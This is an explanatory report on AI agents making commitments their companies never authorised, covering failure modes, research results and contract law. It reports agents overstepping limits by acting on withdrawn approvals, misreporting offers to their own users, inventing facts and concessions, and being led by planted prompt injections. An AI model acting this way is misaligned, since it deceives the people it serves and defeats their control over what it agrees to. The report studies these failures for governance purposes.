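# Unauthorised commitments between companies' AI agents, and how to control them

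## What an unauthorised commitment between two AI agents is

An unauthorised commitment is an agreement that a company's AI agent makes with another company without having been allowed to agree to its terms. Companies' computers have placed orders with each other for decades through the fixed message formats of electronic data interchange, but those systems could only send what somebody had programmed them to send. An agent built on a language model can bargain in free text and accept a clause that nobody wrote beforehand, so it can agree to things that nobody at its company chose. If the other company also uses an agent, the deal can go through before a person on either side reads it.

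### Agents, offers and mandates

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government. It describes an AI agent as built around a language model, which does the planning. Other software turns the model's output into actions, feeds the results back, and gives the model tools such as a memory or a purchasing system. The agent runs in a loop of planning a step, acting, observing what happened and planning again. A chatbot, by contrast, answers and then waits for its user (Gradient Institute, *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*).

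Two companies' agents can exchange offers as ordinary sentences or as forms with fixed fields for item, quantity, price and delivery date. Holland (2026), in *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement*, describes the usual rounds on the platform of Keelvar, the procurement software company he runs. The buyer's agent sends out a complete request, the suppliers' agents bid, the buyer's agent returns a ranking or a target price, the suppliers' agents revise their bids, and an award follows. The commit step is the moment when the agents stop bargaining and make an agreement meant to be binding. Until then, a bad offer does little harm.

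The deploying company is the company that uses an agent, and the counterparty is the company that the agent deals with. The agent's mandate is what the deploying company has allowed it to agree to (subject, price, quantity, terms, time).

In law, an agent is a person with power to act for someone else, the principal. Since 1804, the French Civil Code has let one person give another the power to do something in their name, and the second person may do nothing outside that power. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, a news article of October 2026, cites this rule and notes the difficulty that an AI agent is not a person. *The Secret Agent*, a note by Newcomb and Webb for the Australian law firm Clayton Utz, concludes from this that some person must ultimately answer for what the software does. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) makes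 the same point about US law.

A human agent who exceeds his authority may have to compensate the people he misled. Software can't own assets or owe compensation, so the loss has to fall on one of the companies, or perhaps on whoever supplied the software. Calling a program an "agent" also doesn't settle whether its company must honour the deal. That depends on attribution, the legal rule that determines who is treated as having done what an automated system did.

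### The server purchase, and four ways to go wrong

Reid and colleagues give an example that illustrates most of the problem. A company authorises a procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace, where it negotiates with suppliers' selling agents. Maintenance problems stretch the talks over several days. Partway through, the person in charge notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's identity and access management system, the software that records who may do what. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it settles quantity, price and delivery with a supplier's agent and closes the deal for more than $10,000. The company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

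Here the agent worked from an instruction that was out of date. Small changes to the story give the other cases:

1. The agent breaks a stated limit: its limit is $10,000 and it agrees to pay $12,000.
2. The agent keeps to an instruction that is itself wrong or out of date: it stays under $20,000 when the company meant $10,000.
3. The agent agrees to a term that its instruction did not cover: it buys the servers for $9,000 and accepts a three-year maintenance contract along with them.
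4. The agent does what the company told it to do, but not what the company wanted: told to find the cheapest servers, it buys machines that do not fit the company's racks.

When an agent exceeds a limit, the breach is often easy to identify, but it can be hard to see from a single transaction. *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, illustrates claims against an agent's supplier with a hypothetical agent that is told to buy 10 chairs at $100 each but gets stuck in a loop and buys one chair 1,000 times. Each order in that example is for one chair at the right price, and only the total, $100,000 instead of the expected $1,000, is outside the mandate.

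When an instruction is faulty, whether a deal is authorised can depend on whether it closes before or after the company corrects the instruction. If the server deal had closed at $15,000 before anyone noticed the mistake, the company's own records would have shown an authorised purchase, and the fault would have been the company's alone. After the correction, the same price is unauthorised, although the messages between the two agents have not changed.

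If the instructions did not cover a term, it may be unclear whether the agent breached them. Silence about maintenance contracts might mean "do not buy one" or "use your judgement". A human buyer would usually know which from working at the company. Reid and colleagues point out that an AI agent does not know an organisation's standards of conduct unless somebody supplies them, and that agents are prone to read tasks in ways no employee would, particularly when the instructions leave an assumption unstated.

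The fourth case is not an unauthorised commitment, because the company did allow the deal. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* relays a harsher version from a World Economic Forum article by Rohan Sharma, in which a financial agent renegotiates supplier contracts at scale, as instructed, and the pressure causes a supplier that the company depended on to collapse. Such deals still belong in the discussion, since a company that regrets one will be tempted to call it unauthorised. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* says a company in a dispute might plead that the purchase was a mistake, that it was too large, or that the agent had no authority to make it, and only the last of these pleas is about authority.

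### One company's error, or both companies'

In the server example, the supplier authorised the deal but the buyer did not. The supplier was happy with the price its agent agreed. It has done nothing wrong, may already have packed the goods, and has good reason to hold the buyer to the agreement.

Now suppose that the supplier's agent, to close the sale, also promised delivery in two days, which the supplier never permits. The two agents have then made a deal that neither company authorised and that no person at either firm would have signed. Ambiguous terms can have the same result. Reid and colleagues warn that a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" may mean something different in practice to each side, so each agent can appear to stay within its own instructions while the recorded deal matches neither company's understanding.

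These double errors are sometimes easy to resolve, because both companies have a reason to cancel. But if server prices rise by a fifth in the week after the deal, the buyer may want to keep the agreement even though its agent exceeded a limit. And since nobody chose the deal, nobody may be monitoring it, so the companies might not notice it until there is an invoice.

### Why the company boundary matters

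When both agents belong to one company, a bad agreement between them is mostly a nuisance, because staff can read both agents' instructions and logs, find the error and cancel the order. When the agents belong to different companies, staff can't read the other agent's instructions and logs or cancel the order on their own.

The supplier cannot see that the buyer's limit was $10,000, or that somebody changed it on the second day, and the buyer cannot see what the supplier's agent had permission to offer. Each company keeps its own records and monitoring, so nobody has a full account unless the two have built a system to join them. In all four cases, the supplier may see only that an order arrived and the buyer's agent accepted the terms. Better engineering alone will not solve the problem, because companies withhold some of this information deliberately. A buyer that reveals its spending limit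 to a seller loses its bargaining position.

Reid and colleagues note that a company also loses the power to reverse a commitment on its own once its agent has made it. It needs the counterparty's cooperation, a dispute procedure or a court, all of which work at human speed. Meanwhile, the counterparty may ship goods, set stock aside or commit its own subcontractors.

How bad an unauthorised commitment is depends on what rules the two companies share. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by how they are governed. Under singular governance, one company governs every agent in the system. Under federated governance, several companies put agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, which they agree among themselves or a platform sets. In open environments there is no common authority, and an agent may be unable to tell who its counterpart works for, or even whether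 it is an AI.

The server purchase took place under federated governance. The marketplace had a dispute process, although this was a poor remedy. If the buyer's agent had found its supplier on the open web, the company would first have had to work out whom to complain to. Reid and colleagues advise companies that enter open environments to assume that any counterparty may be hostile, even if it seems cooperative at first. They consider the voluntary standards and registries that might provide some trust largely immature.

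A company can also end up in a riskier setting than it planned for. It may build a purchasing or service agent to deal with human suppliers and customers, and then one of them starts using an agent too. The company's own system has not changed, but its agent is now dealing with another agent that the company does not govern.

### Where such dealing happens in late 2026

Many companies now have an agent on one side of a deal, but far fewer deals have a language-model agent on both sides. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, found that the two dominant patterns were internal productivity agents and outward-facing agents with narrow tasks and strict guardrails. They could not yet say what viable uses exist for outward-facing agents with wide autonomy.

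Procurement is furthest along. Pactum's agents already negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set parameters, and HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates for firms such as DHL and Ryder. In both cases, the other side is still entirely or largely human, according to Reid and colleagues. According to figures printed in Procurement Magazine (2025), Pactum's biggest single deal was worth $140.5 million and its fastest took 87 seconds.

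Keelvar offers the best evidence of live dealing with software on both sides. Holland counts 74 sourcing events in December 2025 in which a supplier's bidding agent answered a buyer's agent, and 1,420 in July 2026, about 8% of that month's events. He expects the share to exceed half by the end of 2027. These are the vendor's own unaudited figures, and July's count was nearly three times June's, so any trend drawn from them is not very reliable. More importantly, Holland doesn't show that the bidding agents are language models. Suppliers "encode their pricing logic once" and the agents then apply it to each request, mostly in trades with formula prices such as freight and packaging. These agents may have more in common with older automated ordering than with an agent that can be talked into a maintenance contract.

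Marketplaces are similar. Retailers' pricing software adjusts prices in response to competitors many times a day, and automated systems bid for advertising space and sell battery power. But Reid and colleagues describe language-model agents in the advertising auctions as a future development.

AI agents can also already make payments. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which reached Australia in January 2026, lets some bank customers authorise an AI agent to complete purchases, and the merchant and the banks can recognise that an agent did the buying. *Mastercard Opens Its Rails to AI Agents* (Russo and Storaker, 2026) reports that Mastercard added Agent Pay for Machines in June, with 31 partners. However, an agent can pay without negotiating. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* describes agents that book flights or renew subscriptions within parameters the user approved in advance, which doesn't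 require the seller to have an agent.

Negotiations with language models on both sides still happen mostly in projects and experiments. A student team built a platform on which agents settle deals between farmers and food buyers in 22 seconds, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How MIT Students Taught AI Agents to Trade* (2026). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let agents trade its employees' belongings in an internal trial called Project Deal. Clubic, citing the Financial Times's sources, reports that Anthropic is now consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate.

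In June 2026 two companies, ClawBank and Shodai, said that two incorporated AI agents had negotiated, signed and carried out a contract with each other for a logo, with a single milestone. ClawBank sets up legal entities and bank accounts for AI agents, and Shodai makes software that tracks agreements and executes their next steps. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, reported the deal as the companies' own account. According to that account, the agents agreed on scope, price, deadlines and acceptance terms, signed through an ordinary e-signature service and linked the signed document to a smart contract, a program that carries out agreed terms automatically.

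The demonstration is interesting, but it is weak evidence of commerce between companies. In the companies' account, "ClawBank agents" did the negotiating, and Shodai's cofounder called ClawBank's agents the counterparties, which suggests that one company may have run both sides. If so, this was singular governance, even though there were two incorporated companies. ClawBank's founder also said that he gave the agents one goal, to find another legal entity and "buy or sell something". That mandate is so wide that it is hard to say which deals would have been unauthorised.

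No court judgment or publicly reported dispute between companies appears to exist yet over a deal in which language-model agents acted for both sides. News coverage up to early October 2026 contains no sign of one, but this is weak evidence that none has occurred, because companies settle quietly, arbitration is usually private, and Reid and colleagues observe that firms have reputational reasons not to report agent failures they find internally. Lawyers mostly write about such disputes as future possibilities. Mayer Brown expects more disputes, but between companies and the suppliers of their agents. The closest rulings concern a chatbot that misled an airline customer and automated systems that worked as programmed but formed contracts their owners regretted. Newcomb and Webb say it is still unknown whether the same principles apply when autonomous agents deal with each other.

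## How two agents reach a deal that nobody authorised

An agent can end up outside its mandate in several ways, and most of them need no bad faith on either side.

### The limit changes during the talks

In the server purchase, the manager cut the limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during the talks, but the agent had read the limit only at the start. Reid and colleagues say only that the final price was above the new limit. A price of $14,000, for example, would be $6,000 below the limit the agent had read but $4,000 above the limit in force.

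The manager fixed the mistake in the right place, and Reid and colleagues blamed how the company had set up its access system. Checking the limit again just before closing the deal would have caught the problem.

Programmers call this a "time-of-check to time-of-use" error. A program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program acts on the old value. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the term to language-model agents, which work through a task in separate steps and assume that nothing has changed in between. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a broader problem, "authorization decay", and points out that expiry dates only partly solve it, because an agent's access token can still be valid after the task is finished or the user has changed the instructions.

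*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested what five models do when their authority ends partway through a task. Each agent had instructions to make a change only while its approval, and the conditions behind it, still held. After the agent started, the approval's owner withdrew it or one of the conditions changed. Agents that weren't told about this mostly went ahead. GPT-5.6 Sol made the unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When the agents received a notice, those counts fell to one and zero respectively, although the notice helped two smaller models less.

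In a third version, the agents got no notice but could check the current status at any time. GPT-5.6 Sol checked in 34 of the 36 runs and made two unauthorised changes. Sonnet checked in 12 and made 22 unauthorised changes. In some of the silent runs, the agents had no tool that could reveal the change, but where an ordinary lookup would have revealed it, every model still went ahead more than half the time. The company in the server example relied on its agent to check, and would have done better to notify it.

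These failures are easy to miss because the task succeeds. Santos-Grueiro also used three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a standard test for agents, and withdrew the agent's authority just before its first change to the database. Four of the five models still made the change in all three runs, and the test gave them full marks because it scores only the final state of the database. A purchasing dashboard could likewise record the server deal as a success because the company got the servers it wanted.

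Products already on the market have had such faults. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories, all since fixed, for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five of them, an approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it. In one OpenClaw fault, which resembles the server purchase, a queued action still ran after somebody had tightened the policy. In the other twelve advisories, nothing changed, but the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running an approved command with different arguments. The advisories concern software commands, so they are evidence about how developers build approvals into agents, not about purchasing.

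A company with up-to-date records can also authorise the wrong thing. Suppose one manager approves a purchase of servers, and the supplier then changes the specification. A second manager approves the new specification but later withdraws that approval. The records now hold a valid approval for the old servers and a current specification for the new ones. A system that checks each separately will pass the order, even though no valid approval covers the new servers. Santos-Grueiro calls this "evidence pooling".

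### One word, two meanings

Two agents can agree on the wording of a deal that their companies understand differently. For example, a supplier's agent might ask whether a purchase is authorised. The buyer's agent answers yes because it has permission to negotiate, but the supplier's system interprets this as confirmation that the buyer's finance department has approved the money. The buyer's agent then sends a message headed "place order". The buyer's company uses that phrase to mean holding the stock until somebody signs, but the supplier treats it as a final order and its warehouse starts packing.

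"Deadline" can cause similar trouble if one company means the day the goods leave and the other means the day they arrive. But a disagreement over "place order" is more serious, because one company thinks the agents are still negotiating while the other thinks they have reached the commit step and made a contract.

Neither agent gets an error message, so the companies may discover the misunderstanding only when the goods or the invoice arrive. Replacing free text with a form can require both agents to fill in a delivery date, but it can't make their companies mean the same thing by "delivery". Reid and colleagues recommend that companies agree on the meaning of such terms beforehand, and note that a hostile agent could exploit any difference in meaning.

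### The agent fills in what nobody told it

Instructions always leave something out. Reid and colleagues give an example from inside one company, where a contractor asks an office chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney and a hotel for two nights. The chatbot sends the booking agent a request that is accurate but omits the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually true, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the request had been a form with blank fields, and the booking agent had been instructed to stop at any blank, it would have asked for the missing details.

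When the agents belong to different companies, the counterparty can supply the missing terms. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), Pan, Lyu and colleagues ran 11,200 negotiations across seven bargaining games and eight models, and looked for agents that proposed or accepted terms outside the game. In one game, an engineer's agent and a manager's agent had to agree on an hourly rate and contract length. One agent offered to cut the rate to $100 in return for guaranteed follow-on work, which was not one of the terms being negotiated. If a real manager's agent accepted that offer, its company would have promised work that nobody had budgeted for.

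This behaviour is hard to train away without losing something useful, because good human negotiators also break a deadlock over price by bringing in delivery dates, volumes or future business. A company that uses a language model to bargain in free text may want this flexibility. In the server purchase, it could get the buyer a better price, but it could also commit the buyer to an unwanted three-year maintenance contract.

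### Project Deal

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real goods on thin instructions. For a week in December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let agents built on Claude trade their belongings. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they might buy, their prices and how they wanted to bargain. The answers became the agent's instructions, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled in ordinary language on Slack, the office messaging system, without ever going back to their owners for approval. Anthropic adds in a footnote that it does not think anyone should deploy agents this way in the real world.

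The company ran four versions of the market at once and honoured only one. The figures of 186 deals and just over $4,000 come from the honoured run, in which every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most advanced model at the time. The four runs together produced 782 deals, so nothing changed hands in about three quarters of them. The participants didn't know which run would be honoured until they had answered a survey about all four.

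Some of the purchases were odd. One employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. Another employee told an agent it could buy itself a present for under $5, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, which are now kept in the office. A third employee's agent offered a free day with her dog. Her agent and the other party's agent arranged it after a long discussion in which one of them claimed to have just moved into a new home.

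*Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*, a commentary from a legal technology site, suggests that the snowboard purchase arguably exceeded the agent's mandate. This seems doubtful, because nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the buyer had ruled out a second snowboard, and a short interview was unlikely to raise the question. The purchase looks more like one that was authorised but that the owner did not want. The ping-pong balls were clearly within the instructions. The invented house move is more worrying, because an agent stated something about its owner that the owner had not told it.

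Project Deal can't show what happens when companies' agents deal with each other. The traders were colleagues who had volunteered, and their shared employer designed the market, supplied every agent and promised to honour the deals. The median price across the four runs was $12, so a bad purchase cost little. Nobody had much reason to trick an agent or dispute a deal afterwards. Anthropic calls the project a pilot and acknowledges that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Its write-up gives no count of how many of the 186 deals went beyond a participant's instructions, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

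Companies may not notice a bad deal afterwards. In two of the runs, some agents used a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and got worse prices. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one. Yet owners rated the fairness of their deals almost identically whichever model they had. If people can't tell from the result that their agent got a poor price, they may also miss an extra term that it accepted.

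### A limit gets lost when one agent briefs another

Companies often split a purchase among several of their own agents. One might negotiate, another prepare the order, and a third submit it. Each later agent works from the previous one's notes, which can wrongly describe a firm limit as a suggestion.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that must not go to an outside vendor until the security team has approved it. The first agent notices that the approval is missing. The note to the next agent still mentions the approval but describes it as a formality to complete later. That agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and tries to send the document anyway.

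When Sun and colleagues passed on the original restriction intact, no agent broke it. When the handoff notes deferred responsibility for the missing approval, the next agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8% of cases. That figure is a poor guide to live systems, because the researchers prompted for particular kinds of weak handoff and the receiving agent's rules allowed it to proceed despite a caveat. Their tests of repaired notes are more informative. Adding a clear label with an instruction to stop reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only a description of the missing approval left them at 73.4%.

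In the server purchase, "do not spend over $10,000 without finance approval" could become "budget about $10,000, finance to confirm". An agent working from the second note might close the deal at $14,000 and leave finance to confirm it afterwards.

One agent working alone can lose a limit in a similar way. During long tasks, agents condense their earlier history to save space, and the summary may drop an instruction. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) compares two runs in which an agent was allowed to plan the reversal of a failed software release but not to carry it out. The runs began with the same steps and diverged only after the restriction was missing from one of them. An agent could also lose a limit during a negotiation that lasts for days, because it would have a long history to condense.

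Delegation can also give an agent powers that nobody meant it to have. Reid and colleagues describe the "confused deputy", in which an agent without permission to do something asks a permitted agent to do it, and the second agent assumes that somebody has approved the request. They also warn that any helpers an agent launched may keep running after a company shuts that agent down. A manager who stops the procurement agent to cancel the server purchase could still receive servers if a helper was still negotiating with another supplier.

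### The agent invents a fact or a concession

A deal can have permitted terms and still rest on a statement that nobody authorised. Suppose the buyer's agent tells the supplier's agent that a rival has offered the servers for $9,500, and the supplier's agent drops its price to $9,400. That price is within the mandate because it is below the new limit. But if no rival made that offer, the buyer's agent got the price by making a false claim in its company's name. An agent can also invent a concession, such as a delivery date that its company never permits.

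Pan and colleagues found that agents made several kinds of false or misleading statements. One agent told the other side that it had raised its offer by $1,000, when it had raised it by only $200, from $10,800 to $11,000. Agents also presented their users' preferences as fixed limits. Human negotiators make such statements deliberately, but it isn't clear that the agents gained anything from them. Across the games, the misbehaviour the researchers counted did not correlate with better results, and they conclude that it is better understood as a failure than as a tactic.

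Once an invented fact enters a record, other agents may treat the record as proof. Reid and colleagues describe an incident from mid-2025 in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a workspace. OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people. A Claude agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as evidence that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. If an agent copied an invented discount into an order record, later agents might be just as hard to correct.

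### The counterparty pushes or misleads the agent

Some pressure from a counterparty is ordinary bargaining, such as when a supplier's agent says that stock is running out or that another buyer is waiting. But Pan and colleagues observed an agent that threatened to turn to other buyers in a game that had none. The supplier might not know that its agent is making such threats, so both companies could have a problem with their own agent as well as a complaint about the other's.

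Planted instructions are more dangerous. A language model receives both its company's orders and the counterparty's messages as text, and can mistake one for the other. Someone can therefore place an instruction in material that the agent was only meant to read for information, which security researchers call prompt injection. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment by Riegler and Gautam that found 506 prompt injection attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An agent that has followed a planted instruction can also pass it on, so a buyer that finds a strange clause in its server contract may blame the supplier when the supplier's agent picked up the instruction elsewhere.

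A counterparty may also persuade an agent to move the conversation to another channel. If the buyer's agent leaves the marketplace to finish the server deal elsewhere, the company could lose the marketplace's dispute process as well as its monitoring.

### The deal closes before anyone looks

The server negotiation was slow enough for the manager to notice the wrong limit, but Pactum's quickest negotiation took 87 seconds. That speed leaves no time for a person to catch a lost limit or an invented concession, though it doesn't by itself make a deal unauthorised. Reid and colleagues warn that when both sides are automated, people can lose the chance to intervene unless the companies deliberately build in points for review.

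Companies could require a person to approve each deal, but people who face constant requests get tired and start approving by reflex. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that too many requests also encourage people to grant broad standing permissions, which brings back the original problem.

The reviewer may also be approving terms that the other side never offered. In Pan and colleagues' games, a participating user had to consent to the final deal but could not see the messages between the two agents. One agent told its user that the other side was offering $52 when the offer was $48. Agents misled or wrongly pressured their own users in 14.3% of the games with a user present. The users were language models, and another model judged the transcripts, so the exact rate is uncertain. But any manager who approves deals from an agent's summary could be misled in the same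 way.

The facts can also change while an agent waits for human approval. Santos-Grueiro examined the human-approval feature of LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. The feature shows the reviewer the situation at the time of the agent's request and, once the reviewer approves, carries out the action without checking again. In tests where something changed during the wait, all 28 actions went through without valid authority.

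### Two sensible agents can make a bad deal

Each company can test its own agent, find nothing wrong, and still get a deal that it wouldn't have accepted. For example, the server supplier might let its agent cut the price by 2% for every extra year of support that the buyer takes. The buyer might tell its agent to accept any change that lowers the price, without mentioning support. The agents could then trade years of support for discounts until they reach seven years, even though the buyer replaces its servers after four and the supplier stops stocking parts after five. Both agents followed their instructions, but the deal includes three years of support that the buyer can't use, and the supplier can't provide the last two.

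Neither company would easily find this problem by testing its agent alone, because the supplier's rule is harmless with a buyer who wants two years of support, and the buyer's rule is harmless with a supplier who offers ordinary discounts.

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) measured a similar gap between what agents can do alone and what they do together. Two agents needed materials from a shared stock for their own projects. They exchanged up to five messages each, then submitted their purchases simultaneously. If their combined requests exceeded the stock, neither got anything. The study used only problems that all its models could solve alone with full information, but pairs of agents still requested too much in 15.7% of rounds.

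A language model that judged the transcripts found that in 41.7% of the failed rounds the agents had made an agreement and then abandoned it. Sometimes the agent that had proposed a split calculated a new one from scratch when it submitted its purchase. Agents also settled too early. They typically explicitly proposed the other side's share in their first message, before exchanging any information, and in the opening rounds about a fifth of these proposals were followed exactly.

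Yao and colleagues then gave one pairing of models full details of each other's projects. Misunderstandings about the other side fell from 37.5% of rounds to 1.0%, but abandoned agreements hardly changed (14.8% before and 13.8% after). So better information would prevent some bad deals but not all. Even if two agents fully understand that they have agreed on eight servers, one might still order ten. The study used small or now dated models in an artificial game, so its percentages may not apply to current purchasing agents.

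Using the same model on both sides may carry a particular risk. Reid and colleagues cite research by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If the buyer's and supplier's agents misread a clause in the same way, neither will question it. Yao and colleagues' results give this some support. When the two sides' goals conflicted, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together achieved 79.8% of the best possible joint score, while pairs of the same model achieved 63.7% and 68.2%.

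### How far an agent resembles a careless employee

People make most of these mistakes too. A human buyer can work from last week's budget, promise something without asking, or give in to a pushy salesman. People also negotiate differently when the person they represent takes part, and Pan and colleagues found a comparable effect in AI agents. When a user took part, the agents won payouts 13.7% higher on average, but their misbehaviour towards the other side roughly doubled.

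The standards for human negotiators are also useful for AI agents. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) turns five duties from American agency law into tests: loyalty, staying within authority, confidentiality, candour and diligence. An agent could close every deal and still fail all five tests, so the benchmark does not use the agreement rate to measure any of these duties.

However, agents lack some of the safeguards that usually limit the damage an employee can do. An employee who hears in a meeting that the server budget has been halved will probably remember it, even if nobody updates the system. She could also lose her job for breaking a rule, whereas an agent faces no real consequences, as Reid and colleagues point out. She would probably find seven years of support strange and call somebody before signing. The salesman might also find it strange and ask whether she was sure. When both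 sides use agents, the deal may go through without either conversation.

A company can have copies of the same agent negotiate with every supplier at once, so one badly written instruction may lead to the same mistake in every deal. A careless employee would affect fewer deals, because one person can handle only a limited number of negotiations.

Afterwards, a manager can ask the employee what she thought she was allowed to do. The company can ask its agent too, but Reid and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the strategy it acted on. The agent might give a plausible explanation for the $14,000 purchase that has little to do with why it happened.

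## Whether an agent's agreement binds the company that uses it

If the agent in the server example agrees to pay $14,000 despite its $10,000 limit, the deal will probably bind its company in the United States, Australia or Germany, because the supplier could not see the limit. This prediction is based on statutes written for simpler software, a United Nations model law that courts do not have to follow, and a few rulings, none of which involved language-model agents on both sides.

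A court would have to decide whether a contract can form when no person has looked at its terms and, if so, whose act the agent's acceptance was. Lawmakers who have considered human review have mostly decided that a contract doesn't need it. They have been less clear about whose act the acceptance is, and scholars disagree about why a company should be responsible for something it did not choose.

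### Contracts that no person reviewed

In the United States, section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) allows two parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or reviewed the terms. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted the act for the states to enact, and nearly every state has done so. Under the act, a company that regrets a deal cannot avoid it by arguing that nobody at either company agreed to it.

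The Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it. In the official comment's example, a carmaker's computer orders parts from a supplier. The supplier's computer confirms the order and processes the shipment because the order falls within preset parameters.

A language-model agent fits the wording of this definition, although its drafters assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its preset programming. But they also foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day produce agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts free to read the definition accordingly. In *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the US law firm Proskauer still treats the status of transactions that AI agents initiate as a foundational question.

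The Act applies only between parties that have agreed to deal electronically. A court can infer that agreement from the circumstances, and two companies that send agents to the same marketplace would find it hard to deny that they agreed. The Act also leaves the ordinary rules of contract in place, so if the two companies mean different things by "place order", section 14 does not help a court decide whether they agreed on anything.

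The federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 (E-SIGN) covers transactions in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, according to a summary from the Wisconsin Legislature. It bars courts from rejecting a contract solely because electronic agents took part in forming it, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. A buyer therefore can't escape a contract solely because no person reviewed it, but it can still argue that the acceptance was not its own act.

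Many other countries have a similar rule, often based on the UN's 2005 convention on electronic contracting. Australia amended its Electronic Transactions Act in 2011 to match the convention.

The newest version comes from the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model laws for national legislatures to copy. It adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and later published the text with an explanatory guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under Article 5, a court may not deny that a contract is valid or enforceable solely because no natural person reviewed or intervened in the actions that formed it. The same rule applies to single actions, such as an offer or an acceptance.

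The Model Law expressly covers systems that can give different outputs for the same input, as most agents built on language models can. Kern, an independent researcher, argues in *From Code to Consent* that UNCITRAL's earlier texts do not adequately address AI's autonomy and that the Model Law is meant to fill this gap. For Article 5 the gap seems small, since the 2005 convention already covered contracts between two automated systems. The Model Law mainly makes it harder to argue that unpredictable software falls outside the rule.

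The words "sole ground" mean that an order can still be challenged on other grounds. If the marketplace's rules required a person to approve every order, for example, the supplier couldn't rely on Article 5 to enforce an order that nobody had approved.

### Article 7 of the Model Law

Article 7 deals with who is treated as having acted when an automated system does something. UNCITRAL started from the position that automated systems are tools with "no independent will or legal personality", so everything they do must be the act of some person. Its drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" in case readers took them to mean that software has a will of its own.

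Paragraph 1 gives priority to whatever the parties have agreed. They may have signed a contract that sets out a procedure for attributing their systems' actions, or accepted a platform's rules. If the server marketplace had a rule that every order from a registered account was the account holder's, that rule would settle the matter between the buyer and the supplier.

If the parties have agreed no procedure, paragraph 2 attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide tells courts to look objectively for the person with the strongest link to the action. It suggests several factors:

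- who deployed the system
- who controlled its operating parameters and the action itself
- who benefited from the action
- what kind of contract it was and what it was for
- what is usual in the trade and between these parties.

These factors matter because several companies may have been involved in the purchase. A software firm might both build the buyer's agent and run it on its own servers. But the buyer deployed the agent, set its limit and was to receive the hardware, so the acceptance would be the buyer's act. The buyer might still have a claim against the software firm, but the Model Law leaves that claim to other law.

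The answer is less direct if the buyer hires a purchasing consultant that uses its own AI agent. Article 7 might attribute the acceptance to the consultant, as the user of the system. Ordinary agency law would then determine whether the consultant, which is a legal person, had bound the buyer. The guide states that Article 7 does not displace that law.

A buyer might argue from the words "for that purpose" that it used the agent to spend up to $10,000, not to spend $14,000. Under the guide, this argument is unlikely to succeed, because the user does not have to know about each operation the system carries out, and a court does not have to find out what the user was actually thinking.

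Paragraph 3 makes the argument even harder to sustain, because a court can't refuse to attribute an action solely because the outcome was unexpected. The $14,000 acceptance would therefore be attributed to the buyer, even if it surprised the buyer's managers. The limit could also count against the buyer at this stage, because a company that sets a limit is controlling the system's parameters, and control is evidence that the company is the user.

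Under paragraph 4, other law determines the legal consequences of attribution. Even if a court finds that the acceptance was the buyer's act, the buyer can still argue that the contract is void for mistake, or rely on Article 8, an optional provision about unexpected actions. UNCITRAL says that attribution is ordinarily a preliminary step, before rules on liability apply.

### Who has enacted the Model Law

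No country appears to have enacted the 2024 Model Law yet. UNCITRAL's overview of the countries that have adopted its texts, dated 1 September 2026, records no enactment, but it has no column for this law (UNCITRAL, 2026). The latest model law it lists is from 2022.

Mauritius has come close. Its *Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*, gazetted in May, recognises contracts formed through "automated message systems". That phrase comes from the 2005 convention, whereas the Model Law uses "automated systems", so the Act may draw more on the convention.

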